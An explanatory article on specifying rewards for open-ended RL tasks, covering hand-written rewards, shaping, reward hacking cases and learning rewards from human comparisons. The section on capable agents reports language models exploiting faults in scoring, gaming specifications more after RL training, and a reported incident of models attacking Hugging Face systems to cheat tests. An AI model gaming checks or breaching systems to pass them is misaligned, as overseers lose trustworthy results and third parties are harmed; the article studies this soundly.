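# Specifying rewards for open-ended tasks: hand-written rewards, human feedback, and rewards learned from video and language

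## What a reward function is and why open-ended tasks lack one

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without being given the right answers. The agent tries something, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Engineers used RL to train AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and have since applied it to fusion reactors and high-altitude balloons. In Go the reward is easy to supply, because the rules determine who has won and a line of code can turn the result into a number. Most tasks that people might give a household robot, or an agent in a building game, have no such rules. Somebody has to decide what earns reward, and nobody knows how to write that decision as code for a task like "build a house in the style of the village".

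### Reward and return

At each step, an RL agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as a key press or a movement of a robot's arm. The surroundings then change, and the reward function assigns a number to what happened. The state is the full condition of the surroundings, and the observation often shows only part of it. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is now usually a neural network, which training adjusts. An episode is one attempt from start to finish.

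Much of the research on open-ended tasks uses Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a world made of blocks. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which the agent had to obtain a diamond. The agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of the items it carried, and it chose an action 20 times a second. An episode ended when the agent got the diamond, died, or reached 18,000 steps (15 minutes of game time). A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, which requires a stone pickaxe and a furnace, and so on back to chopping a tree. The agent earned a reward once for each item on the way: 1 for a log, 2 for planks, 4 each for a stick and a crafting table, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 16 for stone, 32 each for a furnace and a stone pickaxe, 64 for iron ore, 128 for an iron ingot, 256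 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond.

Training aims at the highest expected return, meaning the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones marked down. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the standard definition, which written out from the present step is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent collects a log, planks and a stick in three consecutive steps, for rewards of 1, 2 and 4. Its return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 4 = 6.04. Without discounting, it would be 7.

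In real play the gaps are far longer, so discounting shrinks later rewards much more. A diamond that arrives 18,000 steps from now adds about 169 to the return if γ is 0.9999, but only about 0.000015 if γ is 0.999. The choice of γ can therefore determine whether the diamond has any meaningful effect on the return at the start of the episode.

The item values are also a choice. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an agent trained on the same twelve milestones with a flat reward of 1 for each. An agent that reaches the diamond once in a hundred episodes and otherwise collects nothing would average 15.71 on the contest's scale and 0.12 on the flat scale. An agent that always gets as far as the crafting table and stops would average 11 and 4, so the two scales rank these agents in opposite orders. Kanervisto and colleagues chose steeply rising values to favour agents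 that get close to a diamond over agents that reliably pick up the early items. Even when a task has a clear goal, the designer has to decide how much partial success is worth.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for a goal is a sparse reward, which is 1 if the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise. A dense reward also scores progress along the way, for instance by how far the agent still is from the goal. The distinction is a matter of degree. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* calls its twelve-milestone reward sparse, which is reasonable because nearly all of the thousands of steps go unrewarded.

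Sparse rewards make learning hard because an untrained agent acts more or less at random and can learn only from differences in reward. If every episode returns zero, the agent has no way to tell which behaviour is better. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which an agent can flip one of n on/off switches per step until the row matches a target pattern. Each step before that gives a reward of −1. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, and beyond that size a standard RL algorithm will never come across the target, so the only reward it receives is −1. Encouraging the agent to explore more widely doesn't help, because there are too many patterns to explore.

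The problem is worse in Minecraft. *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a 2022 paper on learning Minecraft from online videos, reports that proficient players need a median of 970 consecutive actions to make a crafting table, and usually more than 24,000 to make a diamond pickaxe, which is one step beyond obtaining a diamond.

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) suggests that a late reward is less of a problem than a reward the agent almost never finds. A reward can be called sparse because few actions lead to a good outcome or because it arrives only at the end of a long sequence, and the paper separates the two. In its mathematical model, an agent learns to move to a target and gets most of its reward for where it ends up. When the target is small, learning time grows exponentially with the agent's initial error. Adding more time steps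 does comparatively little harm, as the agent first learns to reach the target and then improves its route. The model is deliberately simple (the agent commits to all its movements in advance, for example), so the result may not carry over to Minecraft. In the diamond task, the two kinds of sparsity also occur together, since every extra prerequisite reduces the share of action sequences that end well.

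The usual remedy is reward shaping, adding intermediate rewards to guide the agent towards the goal. In the switch problem, a penalty for each switch in the wrong position is enough, since every correct flip then immediately improves the reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that shaping is harder in realistic tasks. They cite a robot that learned to stack one brick on another from a cost function with five fairly complicated terms, each of which needed careful weighting. Designing such a function takes knowledge of both RL and the task, and the designer must already know roughly what good behaviour looks like.

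### Tasks with a success test and tasks without

The research platform MineDojo draws the line between ordinary and open-ended tasks quite sharply. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, define thousands of Minecraft tasks in two formats. A programmatic task has five parts:

- a description of the goal in English
- guidance, such as hints or a recipe
- the starting conditions, including terrain, weather and what the agent carries
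- a success function, which takes the current state of the game and returns 1 or 0
- optionally, a dense reward function

A creative task has only the first three. It carries no success function and no reward.

The 1,581 programmatic tasks cover survival, harvesting, tool-making and combat. Only a small subset have the dense reward, because writing one well takes so much effort. Of the 1,560 creative tasks, the researchers brainstormed 216, drew 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with the language model GPT-3. Fan and colleagues use "open-ended" loosely for the whole collection. The creative tasks are also open-ended in the stricter sense, meaning that they have many acceptable outcomes and no success test that is easy to program.

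"Obtain 1 diamond" is a programmatic task, while "build a haunted house with zombie inside" is a creative one. The success function for the diamond task checks whether the agent's inventory contains at least one diamond, regardless of where the agent dug or how long it took.

For the haunted house, a programmer might begin by requiring a zombie in an enclosed space, but a zombie in a hole in the ground would pass that test. Requiring walls, a roof and a door still accepts a neat new cottage with a zombie in it, which is hardly haunted. Requiring cobwebs and broken windows rejects a ruined stone tower that any player would recognise as haunted. With each added rule, the test still accepts some wrong buildings and rejects some right ones. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) explains that to write such a reward, the designer has to list all the potential outcomes or constraints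 in advance. The paper concerns the BASALT tasks, which are "fuzzy" Minecraft tasks of this kind that people judge by watching videos.

### Stating, measuring and guiding

A task can lack a reward in at least three ways, and a solution to one may not help with the others.

An open-ended task may lack a reward function because nobody can state what counts as success. This is the most obvious problem with the haunted house task. A person may recognise a good haunted house on sight but be unable to give a rule for what makes it good.

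A task can also lack a reward function because the rule for success is clear but the system cannot measure whether the agent has met it. Andrychowicz and colleagues define success at pushing a box as the box lying within a fixed distance of a target point. In a simulator, the program can read the box's coordinates directly, but a robot in a kitchen must work out the box's position from a camera image. MineDojo's agents observe the screen, their inventory, their position and a 3 × 3 × 3 cube of blocks around them, which is too small to take in a house. The simulator can also report the true type of every block in view, but Fan and colleagues treat this as privileged information and leave it out of the benchmark. They do use it when they write dense rewards by hand.

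Lacking a reward function can also mean that the reward gives too little guidance for an agent to learn. Killing the Ender dragon, Minecraft's final boss, is an example. Success is easy to define, and the simulator can check it, but the task may take a human player many days and an agent hundreds of thousands of steps, so an agent rewarded only for killing the dragon would in practice earn no reward.

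The haunted house has all three problems. A human judge who inspects the finished building solves the problem of stating the goal and most of the problem of measuring it, but a single verdict at the end is about as sparse as a reward can be. A dense score may give the agent effective guidance but lead it to build the wrong thing. Roy (2024) makes the related point in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reward has to let the agent learn efficiently and lead to the behaviour its designers intended, and that these two aims often conflict.

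### Where a reward can come from

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the ways to specify a reward. A programmer can write it as code, as for a simulated walking robot that earns reward for staying up and moving forward and loses some for effort. People can judge the agent's behaviour, often by saying which of two attempts is better, and a neural network can learn to predict their judgements. Experts can demonstrate the task, and an algorithm can infer what they were trying to achieve. Video of other people doing the task can supply a standard to compare the agent with, even without a separate record of their actions. A language model can write the reward code or compare descriptions of behaviour. A vision-language model, which relates images or video to text, can score how well the agent's camera view matches a written description of the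 task. MineDojo's own reward, trained on narrated YouTube videos, is of this type. A neural network that produces the reward in place of hand-written code is called a reward model.

Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ordinary RL does the reverse, learning behaviour from a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning also differs from copying the expert's actions, because a reward can still apply in situations the expert never encountered.

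Behaviour doesn't determine the reward. A recording of a player who chops wood and builds a hut before nightfall fits a reward for wood, a reward for huts and a reward for surviving the night. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that even a reward of zero for everything "explains" what the expert did, since every policy is equally good under that reward. Algorithms therefore need a further assumption. Yu and colleagues describe a common one, which is that experts follow a course of action τ with a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward along it. Under this assumption, the all-zero reward explains the expert's behaviour poorly, because it makes the expert's route no more likely than aimless wandering. Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same constant to the total reward of every course of action leaves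 all the probabilities unchanged.

### When the reward and the intention come apart

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward scores and what its designer wanted. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the intended task. A misspecified reward can be harmless as long as no agent finds a way to exploit it.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give an example from NetHack, a dungeon game that players win by retrieving an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back up. Winning is easy to detect but too rare to be useful as a training signal, so researchers commonly reward the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. In a 2021 contest, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim, that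 gave agents more frequent feedback than winning did but reflected the goal less accurately.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. If every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a proxy can meet this definition only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless. In all other cases, some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Whether training will find that change depends on the agent and the task.

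Dharna and colleagues distinguish hacks that exploit a flawed reward from those in which the reward is reasonable but the agent finds a simulator glitch that lets it skip the challenge. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together make up the task. Still, a flawed reward usually requires a new reward, while a glitch requires a fix to the simulator.

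## Rewards written by hand: a boat race and a cow hunt

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the aim is to finish the course quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats, but a boat earns points for hitting targets along the route, not for its progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent trained with this score as its reward. The researchers assumed that an agent that scored highly would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

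According to OpenAI, nobody could score as much by completing the course normally. Circling was therefore the right answer to the problem the researchers had set, so a better learning algorithm would not have sent the boat to the finish line. The score had presumably caused no trouble for human players because they already knew they were in a race.

### A reward for hunting a cow

Hand-written rewards can also work. Fan and colleagues wrote several for MineDojo, and the one for "hunt a cow" is short enough to go through in full. The agent starts with a diamond sword among cows, sheep and pigs, and it fails if it goes for the wrong animal. At each step its reward is

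r = 5h + max(m₀ − m₁, 0) + 200k

Here h is 1 if the agent has just landed a valid hit on the cow and 0 otherwise, and k is 1 if it has just killed the cow. In the middle term, m₀ is the closest the agent had come to the cow before this step, and m₁ is the closest it has come including this step. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 for each block by which it reduces its minimum distance to the cow. This minimum resets after every hit.

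The table shows the scores for an invented episode in which the second hit kills the cow, assuming that the new record starts from the point where the cow stops running.

| Event | Distance to cow | Closest so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode starts | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Agent approaches | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Agent wanders off | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent returns | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent closes in | 2 | 2 | 6 |
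| Agent hits the cow | 2 | starts again | 5 |
| Cow runs away | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent catches up | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Agent hits and kills the cow | 2 | episode ends | 205 |

The rewards total 227, of which 200 is for the kill. The small rewards matter because the kill is many steps away at the start. Fan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a kill 500 steps away adds only about 1.3 to the return, less than the agent gets for walking two blocks in the right direction.

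If the formula instead rewarded every block of approach and took nothing away for retreating, the agent could pace between 10 and 8 blocks from the cow and collect 2 points each time it approached. A hundred rounds would earn as much as a kill, before discounting, and the agent could continue until the episode ended, like the boat in the lagoon. Because the actual formula rewards the agent only for getting closer than it has been before, it can earn at most 12 points for approaching before its first hit.

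The cow runs away when the agent hits it, so the record has to start again. Without the reset, an agent that had once come within 2 blocks would earn nothing for closing the distance from 9 blocks back to 2. The reset lets the agent earn approach points more than once, but each reset requires a hit, and a cow survives only a few.

The formula depends on data that the agent doesn't have. Fan and colleagues took the distance, which is the length of the shortest route to the cow, from the simulator's privileged sensor, and the simulator also has to register valid hits and kills. Only the reward calculation uses these data, so the agent can hunt without them after training. But applying the formula to a YouTube video, or to a robot and a real cow, would first require a system to detect the cow, measure the distance and recognize hits.

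Agents trained with this reward succeeded in 48.3% of their cow hunts, compared with 0.3% for agents rewarded only for the kill. For milking a cow, the success rates were 62.8% and 0%. These are averages over three training runs that differed widely (by about 36 percentage points either way for the hunt). Against the Enderman, a hostile monster, agents trained with the hand-written reward succeeded only 0.3% of the time.

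Even closely related tasks needed different formulas. For milking, Fan and colleagues removed the reward for hits, raised the reward for approaching from 1 to 10 per block, and gave 200 for the milk. For fighting monsters, they kept the 5 for a hit and the 200 for a kill but dropped the reward for approaching. To cover thousands of tasks this way, someone would have to decide for each one which object matters, what event marks success, and which steps along the way to reward and by how much, then check the result for loopholes. The simulator also lacks the data to check some tasks. For example, it doesn't record where the oceans are in a randomly generated world, and searching block by block would take far too much computation, so Fan and colleagues classed "Find an ocean" as a creative task.

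### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The record rule is an improvised way to stop the agent from pacing back and forth to collect reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a general method.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides illustrate the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. The bicycle now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it can earn more by going back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal. The slides cite a real case from 1998, in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

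The solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay the agent only for changes in potential. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position along the road, and there is no discounting, a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back now costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

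The same cancellation happens on any route. Over three steps, the added rewards sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent has no influence over where it starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward may make a worse policy score highest.

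The cow reward lacks this guarantee. Its distance term behaves like a change in potential until the agent lands a hit. The record then goes from 2 back up to 9, and a true potential would subtract 7 points, but the formula does not. Fan and colleagues accepted this small theoretical risk to encourage the chase, and with 200 points for the kill, the agent seems unlikely to gain from exploiting it.

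Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is a bad one. In OpenAI's CoastRunners experiment, the score was the whole reward, so adding potential-based shaping would have left circling as the best policy. DeepMind (2020) instead describes the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. On that view, the real reward was for finishing, and potential-based shaping would have solved the problem because a boat that returned to the same place with the same targets standing would have gained nothing.

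The theorem also doesn't specify which potential to use. The ideal one is the return that the best policy would get from each state, but finding that return would require solving the task first, so designers use estimates. For a grid where attempted moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get the rough number of steps left, and used the negative of that number as the potential. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for several common algorithms, such shaping has the same effect as giving the agent these estimates as its starting guesses. The agent can therefore learn faster from good estimates and still correct bad ones during training. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robotics projects have used simpler shaping without the guarantee.

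### How designers choose the numbers

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on RL for self-driving cars and analysed 10 in depth. They judged that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of those 13 publications, they analysed eight in depth, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

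Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Anyone would prefer the first. Nine of the papers gave enough detail to calculate the total reward for both, and in seven of those the crash scored higher.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before it would score better by staying parked. Suppose a safe trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and a trip with a crash earns −100. A car that crashes on every second trip then breaks even. If trips are 10 km long and the designer wants the car to break even at one crash per million kilometres, a crash has to cost about 10 million. None of the nine rewards came near such a standard. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, by the paper's rough estimate. (One of the nine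 came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

The designers had a reason to keep the penalties low, because an agent that still drives badly may learn to avoid a large penalty by not moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This is also a form of shaping, but the last part of training uses the true penalty.

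Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. The teams wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the reward until the behaviour looked right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 RL practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They then observed 30 people with RL training, mostly graduate students, as each spent an hour on a small task called Hungry Thirsty.

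The agent in this task moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping.

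Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy, for at least some positions of the food and water, was not the best policy for the task. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The agent does best under this reward by staying at the water and drinking forever, which gives 0.3 per step with no risk of the −1, even though the values seem reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant the four conditions are. Most participants (83%) reasoned by asking how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time.

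Booth and colleagues also found that a reward tuned for one training set-up may fail in another. They tested 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty with a simple learning algorithm, using discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The human participants had the same problem. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least for the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms.

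The test was limited to an hour on a toy problem, and professionals with more time might catch more of these mistakes. But Hungry Thirsty is also easier than designing a reward for a car, because it has only four numbers to set and a known correct answer to compare them with.

### What more capable agents do with a flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how an agent's abilities affect reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and an Atari game. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and measured the results with the true ones. They mostly varied the size of the agent's neural network, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations.

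In one traffic simulation, the agent was meant to shorten the average commute but was rewarded for a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

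Five of the nine rewards led to a fall in the true reward, and in four of these five cases the behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. A designer who had tested only smaller agents would have had little warning of the change. The true reward did not fall with the other four rewards. In the Atari game, for instance, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. Larger networks did better on both this reward and the true one, the game score, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints.

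The flawed and true rewards usually rose and fell together, even where hacking occurred. So a designer can't show that a reward is safe by checking that it correlates with the real aim in ordinary behaviour, because training may lead the agent to behave very differently. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes keeping the agent close to a reference policy while it pursues the reward, and reports better results than existing methods.

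Pan and colleagues trained small networks on single tasks. Newer evidence mostly concerns language models that work as agents and are scored by programmed checks, such as test suites that run the code a model writes. A test suite is a hand-written reward, and code can pass it without fully working. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task. The models knew that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked.

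Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. They compared four models before and after RL training for reasoning. The trained versions exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the RL training had used coding problems. Some of the increase may reflect ability more than inclination, because the earlier versions sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it. Telling a model not to exploit its environment substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

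It is less clear whether greater capability in general makes reward hacking worse. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models exploit checks in more sophisticated ways but finds mixed evidence on whether they do it more often. One study in the review found less reward hacking among stronger models. The most serious case it covers is from July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. Making checks harder to exploit helps, but Rogero considers it usually unfeasible to rule out every form of cheating.

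### Where hand-written rewards do well

Despite these failures, a hand-written reward is often a sensible choice because it takes almost no computation to run. The cow formula takes a few sums per step, whereas the reward model that Fan and colleagues trained for the same game has 150 million parameters and needs much more computation for each query.

People can also read a hand-written reward. When the boat started circling, the cause was plain from the scoring rules, and a designer could have changed them. Knox and colleagues used arithmetic, without training any cars, to find seven rewards that favoured a crash over staying parked. Booth and colleagues could calculate the best policy under each participant's four numbers and show where it departed from the task. A reward model has no short formula that would allow these calculations.

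Hand-written rewards work best where a program can measure success directly. Agents trained with Fan and colleagues' hand-written reward for fighting spiders won 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.8% for those rewarded only for the kill. In such tasks, the designer can follow Knox and colleagues' advice to write the true objective separately from any shaping and report the agent's results on both. A patient designer can also break a movement such as a simulated backflip into measurable parts. Language models can now write some of the reward code, as in the Eureka system, but there is still nothing suitable to measure for the haunted house.

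## A simulated backflip taught by human comparisons

A person who can't define a good backflip can usually tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In less than an hour, one of the researchers watched about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the better clip in each. The robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and flip again. Nobody had to demonstrate the movement, which would be hard to do for a body with one leg and no arms.

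Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but mostly for small problems in which someone had already listed the features that mattered. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, used a deep neural network instead and applied the method to Atari games, where the input is the picture on the screen. A lot of later work follows their design, including the models that score chatbots' written answers.

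### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run in parallel:

- The agent acts in the simulator, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
- A person compares pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
- A training program fits the reward model to the answers so far.

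At first the agent moves at random, so the person can only say which clip is slightly closer to a backflip. As the agent improves, the person compares better attempts and draws finer distinctions.

The reward model takes what the agent observed and did at one moment and returns a number. The person never gives such numbers, only verdicts on whole clips, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip 1, and R₂ the sum over clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

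P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because P depends only on the difference, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The comparisons therefore don't determine a zero point for the rewards, so the researchers normalized the predicted rewards to an average of zero before training the agent on them.

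The formula implies that people almost never choose the worse clip when the difference is large. In practice, people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability to

P′ = 0.9P + 0.1 × 0.5

In the example this lowers 0.73 to about 0.71. However far apart the sums are, P′ can't exceed 0.95.

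Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the answers. For one comparison it is

loss = −μ₁ ln P′ − μ₂ ln(1 − P′)

where μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the reverse if the person chose clip 2, and both are ½ for a tie. The program discards "can't tell" answers and adds up the loss over the rest. With P′ at 0.71, the loss is 0.35 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.23 if the person chose clip 2. In the second case, training raises the predicted rewards in clip 2 and lowers those in clip 1.

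A single answer doesn't show which moment of a clip the person liked, but over hundreds of answers, moments that recur in preferred clips get higher predicted rewards. The allowance for random answers also reduces the effect of a mistaken answer. If the two clips' total predicted rewards differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is about 3 with the allowance and 10 without it, so a model trained without it would change its predictions much more to fit the mistake.

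### Choosing which clips to compare

The person judges less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, so the choice of clips could matter a great deal. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. They used the models' average as the reward and their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. A program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed from the agent's latest behaviour and kept those on which the three predictions differed most. If the models put the probability that clip 1 wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, at least one of them will have favoured the wrong clip, whichever the person picks. If all three put it at 0.7, the models have less to learn from the answer.

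In some tasks, this rule gave worse results than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation of their goal, which was to ask the question whose answer would be most valuable. Later results are also mixed. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that choosing uncertain pairs helped with a simulated four-legged robot but not with two easier walking and running tasks.

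One weakness of rating pairs only by the uncertainty of the models' average prediction is that a model can be uncertain simply because the two clips are equally good. If all three models predict 0.5 for one pair, their average is as uncertain as it is for a pair where they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so both pairs get the same rating. But the answer to the first pair can't distinguish between the models, because they all make the same prediction. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew which model was right. It is 0 for the first pair and about 0.35 bits for the second.

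Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared information gain with disagreement and with plain uncertainty, using five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five. Matching random choice is a fairly low standard, but disagreement, the rule from 2017, did worse than random choice with at least one method.

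### How well the method worked

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only for scoring. On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as running or balancing a pole, agents trained on 700 human answers performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Most of the answers came from contractors who had read a short description of the task. The evidence is limited because each task had only one run with human answers, and a researcher answered in place of the contractors on two of the eight tasks.

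The researchers also tested scripted answers, in which a program picks whichever clip has the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful. With 1,400 scripted answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward itself, perhaps because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward. On a task with a four-legged robot called the Ant, human answers worked clearly better than scripted ones. The instructions had asked contractors to prefer robots that were standing upright, which turned out to be good reward shaping.

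The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers used 5,500 human answers per game and blacked out the score so that the reward model couldn't read it. On most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the same number of scripted ones, or slightly worse. Agents trained on scripted answers came close to those trained on the real score in BeamRider and Pong but never caught up in Space Invaders and Breakout. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

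In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the game's real score. The player scores by overtaking other cars, which an untrained agent almost never manages. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which in effect turned a sparse reward into a dense one.

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, and the experiments with people took 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost nearly as much as labour.

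That conclusion depends on the clips being short, and a finished Minecraft house takes far longer to judge. The clip length was a compromise. People learned little from single frames, and with very short clips they needed a moment to understand what was happening. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less per second of video. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which the initial time needed to understand a clip stopped mattering.

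### The same backflip with a hand-written reward

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, compares the 900 answers with a reward function that the researchers wrote for the backflip themselves. It took them two hours:

```python
def reward_fn(a, ob):
    backroll = -ob[7]
    height = ob[0]
    vel_act = a[0] * ob[8] + a[1] * ob[9] + a[2] * ob[10]
    backslide = -ob[5]
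    return backroll * (1.0 + .3 * height + .1 * vel_act + .05 * backslide)
```

`ob` is the list of measurements from the simulator, and `a` is the list of turning forces the agent applies to the robot's three joints. In the standard Hopper simulation, `ob[7]` is the speed at which the torso rotates, `ob[0]` is its height, `ob[5]` is its forward speed, and the last three measurements are the speeds of the joints. The minus signs make backward rotation and backward movement count as positive. The `vel_act` line multiplies the force at each joint by the joint's speed, so its value is large when the robot pushes hard into a movement, as when it jumps.

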